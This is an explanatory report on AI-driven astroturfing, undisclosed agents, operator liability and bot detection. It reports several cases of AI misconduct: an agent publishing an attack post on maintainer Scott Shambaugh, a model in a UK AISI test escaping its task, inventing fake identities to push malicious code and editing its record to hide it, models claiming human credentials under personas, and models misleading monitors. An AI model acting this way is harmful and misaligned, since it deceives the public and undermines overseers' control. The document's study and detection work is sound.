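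Nobody knows who sent the responses. The paper describes the pattern as consistent with the tobacco industry's past efforts to flood consultations, but says it cannot attribute "source, intent or commercial sponsorship". The consultation required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did so. It did not ask about links to the vaping industry, which had at least as much to lose from this proposal. The paper recommends adding explicit questions about conflicts of interest. Such questions help with companies that reply under their own names, but an anonymous sender of 90,000 fake responses would readily answer them falsely.

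The senders have faced no known penalty, but the department discarded their responses and the ban went ahead. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the case as the first documented large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. That may be partly because governments rarely publish how many responses they discard.

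### Personas for hire

The services most similar to publishing agents sell the use of invented personas. In 2025, Anthropic described an influence-for-hire business that ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. The operators gave each persona a political outlook that suited a client, and Claude decided whether the persona should comment on, like, share or ignore other people's posts. The campaigns ranged from promoting the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business to supporting politicians in Kenya. If someone accused a persona of being a bot, it was supposed to reply with humor or sarcasm.

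The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their posts went viral. Anthropic discovered the business because the operators were giving their instructions to Claude on Anthropic's own service. It banned the operators' Claude accounts but did not publicly name them or their clients. As far as outsiders can tell, the operators faced no penalty beyond having to find another model.

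Doublespeed, the startup with the phone farm, openly sold AI-generated influencers but hid which accounts were its own until the hack. The only known consequence is an AI label that TikTok may have added to those accounts.

### How the operators came to light

Discovering that a campaign is fake and discovering who is behind it are separate problems, and different evidence solved them.

| Case | First sign of something wrong | What identified the people behind it |
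|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, industry side | People denied writing comments; text analysis | Stolen data, a shared upload account, company records, interviews |
| Devumi | Bots copied real people's profiles | Business and court records |
| Reddit experiment | The researchers' email | The same email |
| CiviClick emails | An unusual number of messages | Public records; the consultant took credit |
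| Vape consultation | Impossible form entries, few internet addresses | Nothing so far |
| Influence-for-hire personas | Instructions given to Claude | Not publicly identified |
| Doublespeed | A hack | The same hack |

Reading the text helped only in the net neutrality case, where it showed that comments followed a template but not who had sent them. Ordinary readers can sometimes spot fakes too, as they did with some of TruHeight's bot comments, but they didn't spot enough to stop the campaign. The wording didn't reveal who was paying in any of these cases.

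Just after the Attorney General's findings appeared, the security expert Schneier (2021) argued that investigators had detected the net neutrality fakes because they were crude, and that AI would produce huge numbers of comments that seemed genuine. He was right that AI would make the text harder to detect, since Kao's method depended on finding one template behind a million comments, and a language model can write comments without one. But better writing would not have hidden the stolen email addresses or the single account that uploaded 1.9 million comments, or stopped people from telling reporters that they had never heard of the campaign.

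Agents threaten that last kind of evidence mainly because they can invent people, rather than because they write well. LCX and Devumi used the identities of real people, who could complain. The night-shift nurse doesn't exist, so she can't. The net neutrality case contained a hint of this problem. Investigators traced the industry's comments, which used real names, to Broadband for America. They never found the source of 1.6 million comments on the other side, which relied mostly on made-up names. Earlier astroturfers used real people's names partly because regulators expected real addresses and believable people were tedious to invent. Social media users don't have to give an address, and a model can invent 40 people in a minute.

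Money leaves a better trail, at least when several companies are involved. Broadband for America's campaign needed consultants, subcontractors and invoices. Anyone who sells fake people also has to advertise to find buyers, and some sellers boast. Doublespeed had a sales pitch, and Klink claimed credit for the emails. The supplement seller who runs an agent herself has no contractor who might fall out with her and no vendor who might boast about the work. Her trail might consist of a model subscription, some phone numbers and the agent's logs, mostly held by companies that have no reason to check them.

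Known astroturfing cases overstate how often stolen names and paper trails expose operators if undetected operations rely on invented people and few contractors.

### What it cost them

The penalties were small and mostly fell on intermediaries. Broadband for America's members got the repeal they wanted and paid no fine, because they had worked through contractors. The Attorney General's finding depended on what the companies knew, so a client benefits from not asking how a supplier produced 1.5 million supporters in a few weeks. A client who buys "grassroots engagement" from a firm that runs agents could also avoid asking how the firm produces it. TruHeight is the exception among the commercial cases because the FTC charged the seller and not the contractor, but the complaint described a founder personally giving instructions about the bots.

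Punishment also came late. Even a much larger fine in 2021 would not have undone the 2017 vote, and the California board had voted months before the *Times* published its investigation. The British health department never found the culprit or punished anyone, but it did better because it checked the responses before counting them. It could check them because every response came through a form it controlled and the bots were clumsy. A regulator reading its email has much less information to check, and someone scrolling past the nurse's story has only the story and the profile.

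## Who answers for an agent that conceals itself without being told to?

The net neutrality contractors, the Zurich researchers and TruHeight's co-founder all chose to deceive people, but the owner of the sleep-supplement company might not have. If she told her agent only to raise sales, and it invented the nurse by itself, no person decided to mislead readers. How often this will happen depends on what agents do when their instructions don't mention disclosure.

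### What agents do by default

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is AI. Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally leave disclosure to their customers. Six agents present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and Browser Use markets its agent as browsing "like a human". The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers have written down.

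Two experiments tested behavior, though on models rather than complete agents. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Are you a human?" in 20 wordings, running 7,000 text trials per model. Most of the models almost always admitted to being AI when their instructions described them as a helpful assistant. When the instructions instead said something like "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old", disclosure fell below 50% in most of them, even though nobody had told them to lie. When the instructions forbade them to say they were AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time.

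The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model claimed to be human. They also asked only one question per conversation, and only in English.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, used a less direct test. He gave 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the role of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner or classical musician, then asked four questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired it. The study collected 19,200 responses, including some from two neutral conditions with no professional role. The models acknowledged being AI at least 99.8% of the time in the neutral conditions, but 36.2% of the time when given a professional role. The rate was 60.1% for the financial advisor and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. One model in the neurosurgeon role described attending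 medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations.

Diep never asked the models outright whether they were AI, so his results show only what models volunteer. A person playing a surgeon might also answer his questions in character. The results still matter for persuasive stories, because readers seldom ask whether a nurse telling her story is an AI, but they often want to know how she knows something.

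Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the instructions for the neurosurgeon role raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Larger models did not reliably disclose more often, and individual models' average disclosure rates in professional roles ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%.

The supplement agent would probably do worse than these models if it wrote the nurse's biography itself, because it would be giving itself the kind of instruction that suppresses disclosure, but this is a guess. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, and neither included Claude.

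Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lets a business give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. That rule doesn't help someone who reads a post without asking whether an AI wrote it. Anthropic's usage policy also requires businesses to tell people when a consumer-facing chatbot or agent is AI. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from using its services for deceit, spam, impersonation or political campaigning. A customer who breaks these rules risks losing the account.

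### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent running the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The post's web address gives its title as "gatekeeping in open source: the Scott Shambaugh story".

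The agent didn't hide very well that it was software. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed that the profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a running joke among users of the agent framework OpenClaw. Shambaugh already knew what an AI label would have told him, but he didn't have the name of anyone responsible for the post.

The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, copied on Longterm Wiki, they described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. They didn't explain why they left it running for six days after it published the attack.

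Press coverage of the episode produced a second, smaller case when Ars Technica ran an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had made some up when it couldn't open his site. The publication then admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. In both cases software wrote something about Shambaugh that apparently no person had checked, but in the second he could ask an editor for a correction.

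### The fake accounts in a government test

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, left the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

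This was astroturfing used for hacking. An agent that invents several people to win over one maintainer is using the same method as the supplement agent, whose invented widower backs up its invented nurse.

AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone. It also hadn't forbidden deception, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and in some runs a mistake in the task description made the agent's goal look impossible without breaking the rules. These conditions don't fully explain the behavior, since in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs out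 of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

During the incident, Mythos 5 had described its targets as characters in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked whether an honest mistake could explain the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. With about four facts added, the model usually said, if asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, yet even with 16 added it attacked in every sample. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

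Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and the researchers suspect it behaved better partly because it recognized tests more often.

An operator can't safely rely on asking an agent whether a plan is acceptable, because the agent may answer correctly and then do the opposite. The explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it. All of this evidence comes from hacking tasks, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with a marketing agent and a sales target.

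### Telling the agent's choice from the operator's

The AISI test had a complete record of the agent's instructions, but outsiders usually have only the posts. Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, shows how little posts reveal about who decided what. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 Moltbook accounts over 17 days in January and February 2026. Its software classified 12.9% of them as manipulative, for example because they claimed false authority or created a sense of urgency, though the researchers warn that this category is probably too broad.

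Some of the supposed agents on Moltbook were people. The site asks posters to pass a verification test meant for agents, but a person can get around it and post through an agent's account. The paper cites one estimate that humans may have influenced a majority of active accounts. It also found two spam campaigns that published thousands of posts in bursts, up to about 5,000 in a minute, which looks more like somebody's script than thousands of agents posting independently.

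Even a real agent starts from text that a person wrote, typically configuration files in which its operator specifies the agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. 10a Labs calls this "delegated agency" and considers these agents closer to directed personas than to independent actors. But once an agent is running, it also reacts to what other agents post, so it can say things its operator never thought of.

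Suppose the supplement agent's logs contain the order to raise sales, a personality file with instructions to be warm and speak from the heart, and a tip it read on Moltbook that personal stories sell. The invented nurse could have come from any of these, or from the model's training. The operator wrote the order and the personality file but didn't ask for a lie in either. There may be no correct answer to whether she or the agent invented the nurse, and a court would need a lot of expert time to look for one.

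### Laws that require intent, and laws that don't

Some laws depend on what the operator intended or knew. California's bot law, SB 1001, requires an intent to mislead, which an operator can deny if the agent came up with the deception. Fraud claims generally require that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. An operator who never read the posts has a reasonable argument that she didn't know they were false, but a weaker argument against recklessness if she had reason to expect the agent to invent customers.

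Liability under most consumer-protection law doesn't depend on intent, and neither do the disclosure and labeling duties in the EU's AI Act. A post can be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A business can also violate the Consumer Review Rule by creating a fake testimonial unintentionally, and if its own agent wrote the testimonial, the business very probably created it, since nobody else did. Civil penalties under the Rule do depend on knowledge, so a seller who really didn't know might have to repay her customers without paying a penalty.

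Laws that depend on intent give an operator a reason to leave instructions vague and avoid checking the results. Broadband for America's members benefited similarly from not asking how their contractors found so many supporters. Using an agent makes this easier because no contractor can later testify about what the client really wanted.

### The operator's duty to supervise

Under negligence law, people who fail to take reasonable care are liable for the resulting harm, even if they didn't intend it. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the state's general rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. What counts as ordinary care in running an agent is unsettled, but the evidence suggests a minimum. An operator who gives an agent a persona should explicitly tell it to admit what it is, since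 Diep's results show that one sentence can make a large difference. The operator should also read a good sample of what the agent publishes and be able to stop it quickly.

The operator in the Shambaugh case could have stopped the agent but left it running. The first post may have been hard to foresee, but the operator then had six days to take it down, apologize or switch the agent off. A negligence claim based on those six days would be much stronger than one based on the original setup. Splitting the work among several AI companies also weakens the operator's position, because it left the operator as the only one who could notice a problem.

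AISI did better on this point. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of a security alert and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the malicious activity had started three days before, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. If a commercial operator made a similar admission after its agent harmed someone, the victim's lawyer would use it against the operator.

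Supervision gets harder as the number of accounts grows. One person can read everything a single agent posts on a blog, but not what 1,000 accounts say to strangers all day. She could use another AI system to check the posts, though Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model that writes false justifications for its actions can mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. A court could find someone careless simply for running more accounts than she can supervise.

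### The provider's duty of design

The operator can't fix every failure to disclose. Gausen and colleagues added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to their models' instructions, but disclosure stayed below 25% when the models were also instructed to hide that they were AI. The researchers want developers to build disclosure into the model, through training or filters that recognize the question and correct the answer. A trained behavior stays with the model even if a business leaves the AI label off its website.

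The proposal would help most with careless operators. A determined operator can retrain a downloaded model, and the proposal doesn't help readers who don't think to ask. The researchers also considered a standard phrase that would make any model identify itself, but rejected it, partly because attackers would know which phrase to train a model to ignore.

A duty of design would at least give providers something specific to test. In Diep's study, disclosure was nearly 100% under neutral instructions, so a company that tested its model only that way would have missed the failures. He recommends testing with the roles that the model will play in use. Now that such results are public, a provider that sells ready-made personas would struggle to claim that it couldn't have known about the problem.

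However, it is often unclear who the responsible provider is. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on a model made by another company, and a business customer may write the instructions. HubSpot's agents, for instance, combine OpenAI's models, HubSpot's templates and the customer's settings. The customer can't inspect the model and may use the agent in ways HubSpot can't foresee.

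The EU at least assigns the duty to whoever provides the finished system. In the United States, product-liability law mostly deals with physical injury and property damage, and someone who wasted $40 on pills has suffered neither. The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case also makes it harder to act against the maker of a general-purpose tool.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, an operator or provider sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, applies this rule to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system. Labor unions supported the bill, and the technology industry group TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*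 (2025).

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new liability. Someone in Shambaugh's position would still have to prove every part of a claim such as defamation, starting with a false statement of fact, which is not easy when a post mostly expresses outrage. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame. A supplement seller could blame her vendor, and the vendor could blame its model supplier.

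AB 316 probably doesn't fix laws that require intent. A seller sued under such a law could still argue that she never meant to mislead anyone. She could do so without blaming the AI for the harm, because the plaintiff must prove intent and nothing in AB 316 removes that burden.

Operators' most useful remaining argument is that the harm was unforeseeable, but it is getting weaker. In early 2026 an operator could fairly say she hadn't expected an agent to publish an attack on someone or invent people to get its way. That claim has been much harder to believe since AISI published its report in August 2026, at least when it comes from a company that works with agents.

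### Objective standards

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin made a broader proposal in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They note that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. If AI systems have no intentions, applying those rules to them literally would let people escape liability by having software do what an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin would have courts judge the system's conduct by objective standards, either by asking whether it was reasonable or by treating the system as if it intended the foreseeable results. Liability would fall on the people and companies who design and use the system, because software can't pay damages or learn from a lawsuit.

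The test for the supplement seller would be how the law would treat a human marketer who posted the same stories. A marketer who posed as a recovering nurse would be deceiving readers, and the seller would usually be responsible for it. She shouldn't be less responsible because she used an agent instead.

The AISI investigation gives this approach some unexpected support. Even with access to the model's written reasoning, the researchers couldn't determine what Mythos 5 "really" believed about its targets. Its answers when asked didn't match its actions, and in many runs it attacked without mentioning possible harm. A legal test based on the model's conduct would need only the record of the fake accounts and would avoid the question of belief, which a test based on the model's beliefs would have to resolve.

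One objection is that "reasonable" has no settled meaning for a machine. People know roughly what to expect of a careful driver or journalist, but there is no established practice for careful agents. Comparing the agent with a human marketer solves this problem when the agent invents customers, but works less well for conduct that no human would attempt, such as holding 10,000 slightly different conversations in a day. A court would have to decide whether all those conversations together were acceptable, even if each one might be acceptable from a person.

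### Strict liability for operators

Under strict liability, an operator would have to pay for harm caused by her agent's deception even if she had taken every reasonable precaution. Employers are already in roughly this position, since they answer for what employees do wrong in the course of their work.

Supporters of strict liability can argue that fault is too hard to prove, because the operator has the logs and configuration files while the person the agent deceived has only a screenshot. Strict liability would make it unnecessary to find out who thought of the nurse. It would also give operators a reason to read their agents' posts, since they could no longer avoid liability by not looking. And it would affect how many accounts people run. If even a well-instructed agent sometimes deceives someone, an operator with 1,000 personas causes more harm than an operator with one, though both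 may be equally careful. Under a negligence rule, neither pays for that remaining harm, so their readers bear it.

Opponents of strict liability can reply that the operator may be the wrong person to hold responsible. A volunteer who uses an agent because she writes poorly in English can't retrain the model, and she may have chosen it because the vendor promised it was honest. She could sue the vendor, but that takes money, and the terms of service may rule it out. If the companies best able to prevent the deception don't pay for it, strict liability could discourage careful people from using agents without making the agents more honest.

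The First Amendment is a further obstacle in the United States. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without some degree of fault, since publishers who feared paying damages for honest mistakes would say less. A court would probably apply this rule to a post like the one about Shambaugh, at least if it treated gatekeeping in open-source software as a matter of public concern. The protection does not extend to misleading advertisements.

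Strict liability makes the most sense for agents that sell things, because the operator profits from invented customers and an honest seller loses little if she can't use them. Consumer law in both the United States and the EU already comes close to strict liability. For agents that argue about politics or contribute to software, a negligence rule is easier to defend, and courts could make it more effective by presuming carelessness when an operator can't produce the agent's instructions and logs.

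Under either rule, the injured person has to find somebody to sue. Shambaugh heard from the operator only because the operator chose to contact him, and he still couldn't name them in public. The threat of automatic liability would have given the operator another reason to keep quiet.

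## Can undisclosed agents be detected?

Nobody can hold an operator responsible for a hidden agent until someone notices the agent. Scott Shambaugh could tell immediately that he was dealing with software, but nothing indicates this to the night-shift nurse's readers.

Researchers have tried to detect four different things:

| Target | What the detector measures | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
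| A single text | Word choice, and how predictable each word is | A language model probably wrote this post |
| An account | Profile, posting times, contacts and content | The account resembles known bots |
| A group of accounts | Similar wording, timing, links and contacts | The accounts probably act together |
| A conversation partner | A person's own impression | The person thinks the other party is AI |

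None of these results proves that anyone broke a disclosure rule. A text detector can't distinguish an agent's comment from one that a person drafted with a chatbot, and an account that looks automated may be openly automated, like one that posts automatic weather warnings.

### History: Botometer and its critics

For years the best-known bot detector was Botometer, which Indiana University researchers launched in 2014 as BotOrNot. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes a public service that compared Twitter accounts with known bots on more than a thousand features. According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study that used the tool on pandemic-era tweets, these features covered personal data, friends, social networks, timing, language and emotion.

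To build tools of this kind, people label a set of accounts as bots or humans, and a program learns which combinations of features separate the two. It then gives each new account a score between 0 and 1, and many researchers have counted anything above 0.5 as a bot. In tests, Botometer's fourth version reached an AUC of 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen bot from the test data would score higher than a randomly chosen human 99% of the time.

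Botometer did worse on unfamiliar accounts. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected its scores over three months for 4,134 English and German accounts that they already knew to be bots or humans. The scores were imprecise, especially when the language changed. They also shifted as accounts became more or less active, so a person could count as human in one month's study and as a bot in the next.

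*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports a manual inspection of hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots. None was a social bot in the usual sense of an automated account that uses AI to steer discussions or promote something. The dispute is partly about definitions, since an automatic news feed is a bot but not a social bot in this sense.

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) explained in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* why bot detectors had scored so well. On one widely used dataset, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from an earlier project on how people report natural disasters. On another dataset, asking only whether Twitter had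 verified the account gave 82% accuracy, within five percentage points of the best published detector. That dataset's creators had automatically labeled every verified account as human.

A program that learns such quirks learns little about bots. Hays and colleagues trained a detector on nine of ten datasets, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every dataset. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on bots and on humans, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored between 52% and 62% in seven of the ten tests. It scored higher in the other three, but those datasets shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

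*Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide for researchers, recommends labeling a batch of accounts from the setting under study and training a detector on them, but notes that this often isn't feasible. The advice is even harder to follow when detecting agents, because the people labeling the accounts must be able to recognize them.

### History: the fox8 botnet

The operators of an early network that apparently ran on ChatGPT exposed it through carelessness. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often used a stock sentence identifying it as an AI language model, and some automated accounts tweeted these refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

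In a sample of 100 of those accounts, Yang and Menczer judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the rest repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. The researchers then collected every account that linked to those sites and found a network of 1,140, which mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

A typical fox8 account might have looked ordinary by itself, since most were more than seven years old and many occasionally posted selfies that the operators had stolen. The network as a whole looked much stranger. Each account followed about 13 others in the group, with little variation, whereas real people's follower counts vary widely. Any two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group of people who had posted the same phrase.

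Yang and Menczer also found that the best available detectors of AI-written text could not reliably distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones. This was an early sign that relationships between accounts would be a better clue than their writing.

Operators still make mistakes that reveal their use of AI. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) investigates an AI-driven influence campaign partly through instructions to the model that leaked into the campaign's text. Such leaks are excellent evidence, but they expose only operators who are careless.

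### Short posts

Text detectors work in two main ways. Some measure how predictable the words are, because a language model tends to choose likely ones. Others are classifiers that learn from large collections of human and AI-written text. A tweet contains little text for either kind to analyze. The 2021 paper *TweepFake* tested 13 detectors on 25,572 real tweets and concluded that even expert readers could find it hard to recognize short machine-written texts from models such as GPT-2, which is primitive by today's standards.

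Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, ran a much larger test with a realistic opponent in mind. They had several models write 505,159 posts on 11 contentious topics, including abortion and climate change, and compared them with tweets that people had written before March 2022. Some of the models were standard versions. The researchers had trained others further on ordinary tweets, which is cheap and needs little expertise. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show how much this mattered:

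| Who or what judged the posts | Accuracy, standard GPT-4o | Accuracy, GPT-4o trained on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that had learned from the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Humans wrote half the posts in the software tests, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Standard GPT-4o's tweets were recognizable because they were longer and had far more emojis than human tweets, but most such differences shrank or disappeared after the extra training.

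The classifier learned from samples of the model it had to detect. A platform would rarely have these, because an operator is unlikely to hand over samples from a private model. Posts from a similar model aren't a good substitute. In one test on a small Llama model, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when the classifier learned from another version of the model that differed only in how many tweets it had been trained on.

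These numbers probably overstate how well detectors work, because GPT-4o is now an old model and the researchers didn't try to defeat any particular detector. But they tested only English posts of tweet length, and longer texts are easier to classify. So a detector might do better on the nurse's full recovery story than on her one-line answer about grogginess.

### Accounts run by language models

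An account offers more evidence than a single post. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a proposed detector for accounts that use language models, combines profile details, the meaning of posts and patterns of behavior. For one measurement, it compresses the sequence of an account's actions, much as a computer compresses a file. A sequence that keeps repeating "post, reply, share" shrinks more than a typical person's more varied activity.

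Regular timing is only a hint that an account is automated. A shop employee who schedules a week of posts every Monday may look like a machine, and an agent that answers readers may look irregular because its activity depends on when they write. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that detectors combining text, images, timing and the network of interactions improve F1 scores on the TwiBot-22 benchmark by up to nine percentage points. The F1 score combines the share of bots that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

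That improvement comes from a benchmark, so the criticism by Hays and colleagues may apply to it too. TwiBot-22 also dates from 2022, before an agent like the supplement seller's was practical. A better test would use recent accounts known to be agents, but researchers have few examples. A Clemson University report, *digital yard signs*, describes one network that tried to influence the 2024 US election with at least 686 AI-run accounts and more than 130,000 posts. It adds that researchers had identified and thoroughly studied relatively few large campaigns of this kind.

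### Coordinated groups

Investigators can also look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes a method for finding campaigns that reuse the same text:

1. Software converts each tweet into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares every pair of tweets and links those with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is the maximum.
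3. A clustering program looks for groups of tweets with many links among them.

The method picked out 14,213 tweets about #StopTheSteal, the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, and 11,905 about the #Plandemic conspiracy theory. Counting only campaigns with at least five posts reduced these totals to 2,276 and 1,563. Estimates of coordination therefore depend heavily on how many posts researchers require before they count a campaign.

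Language models make it harder to detect campaigns by looking for similar messages, because the models can express one message in many ways. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues found in *Lost in Transformation* (2023) that simple similarity measures no longer captured campaigns that used language models. They instead classified individual messages and watched how the results changed over time. This could reveal a campaign if it released a large amount of artificial content at once, even though the classifiers often misjudged individual messages.

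Grimme, a member of that team, has since extended the idea in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE, November 2026). Grimme used a GPT model to write messages and planted them in real streams of posts, so the correct labels were known in advance. Of several detectors tested on single messages, one built on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, did best. When Grimme combined that detector's results by time, user and topic to see where suspicious messages clustered, the planted campaigns showed up clearly.

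Detection that is unreliable for a single post can become reliable across many posts from the same account. As a rough calculation, suppose a detector flags 72% of AI-written posts and 28% of human ones, about as well as the best classifier did against the GPT-4o version trained on tweets. One flag would be weak evidence. But among 100 posts from one account, the detector would flag about 72 if a model wrote them all and about 28 if a person did, so chance would almost never make one case look like the other.

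Combining a detector's results across many posts works only if its mistakes are independent of one another, and often they aren't. If a detector mistakes a person for an agent because of how she writes, it will probably make the same mistake on her later posts. After 100 posts, that repeated mistake would look like overwhelming evidence. Looking at when accounts post and what they discuss also helps, because an unusual writing style doesn't explain why dozens of accounts start discussing the same subject in the same hour.

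Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This result is less certain than the one for planted messages because nobody knows who or what wrote the real posts. Some of the increase may have come from ordinary voters who had started using chatbots to draft posts, and a big news event could make many of them post at once.

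### Why coordination is harder to hide than style

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compares campaigns from several continents and finds very similar patterns in all of them. It offers two explanations. The first is that the people who run the fake accounts do it as a job and don't personally care about the cause, so many put little effort into making each persona distinct. The second is that any information campaign has to coordinate its messages.

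AI agents remove most of the first problem, since a model can produce 40 distinct personalities almost as easily as one, but they don't remove the second. The supplement seller's accounts can differ in vocabulary, mood and posting hours, but they must all steer readers towards the same pills or she gains nothing from them. Even with AI agents, activity too sparse to leave any pattern would also reach fewer readers.

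Forty accounts may still be too few to stand out, particularly if thousands of real customers also mention the product. The finding that campaigns remain visible when they release a lot of artificial content at once is little help in detecting a small campaign that posts slowly.

Genuine movements coordinate too. A union may ask its members to post the same message at noon, and many of the near-identical net neutrality comments came from real people using a standard letter. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026), similar posts at the same time don't prove an intent to manipulate. An investigator also needs evidence, such as device, login or payment records, about whether separate people control the accounts.

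Platforms hold most of that evidence, and outside researchers have lost access to some of it. Yang and Menczer could search Twitter's history through an interface for researchers, but the company later began charging for that kind of access, so Dawkins and colleagues took their human tweets from older collections. Access is also very limited at Meta and Reddit, according to the Weizenbaum Institute.

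Outsiders have trouble checking the bot counts that platforms report. Hays and colleagues point out that companies keep their detection systems secret and may have reasons to misstate the numbers. When Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company said bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from. Musk claimed the share was much higher, and the public had no way to tell who was right.

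### What people notice in conversation

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can detect AI agents by talking with them rather than only reading their posts. Participants worked in groups of three over live text chat on tasks that included creative writing and an ethical dilemma. In many groups, one or two of the teammates were AI agents, which the researchers revealed only after the study.

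Afterwards, 786 participants made 1,572 judgments about whether a teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. They labeled 31.7% of AI teammates and 27.6% of human teammates as AI. They scored 0.117 on d′, a measure of the ability to tell the two apart. Zero means no ability, and the difference from zero was not statistically significant. People who knew more about AI did no better.

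A statistical model that used features of the dialogue, such as vocabulary and tone, identified the AI teammate in 95.3% of the groups that had one agent and two humans. Its AUC was 0.983, and it did just as well without response times. Participants were suspicious of quick or scripted-sounding replies, but these had little to do with whether a teammate was human.

This result is less encouraging for platforms than it looks. The statistical model learned from other conversations with the same kinds of agents doing the same tasks, but a platform would face agents from many operators with different instructions. The same difficulty made Botometer's test scores misleading.

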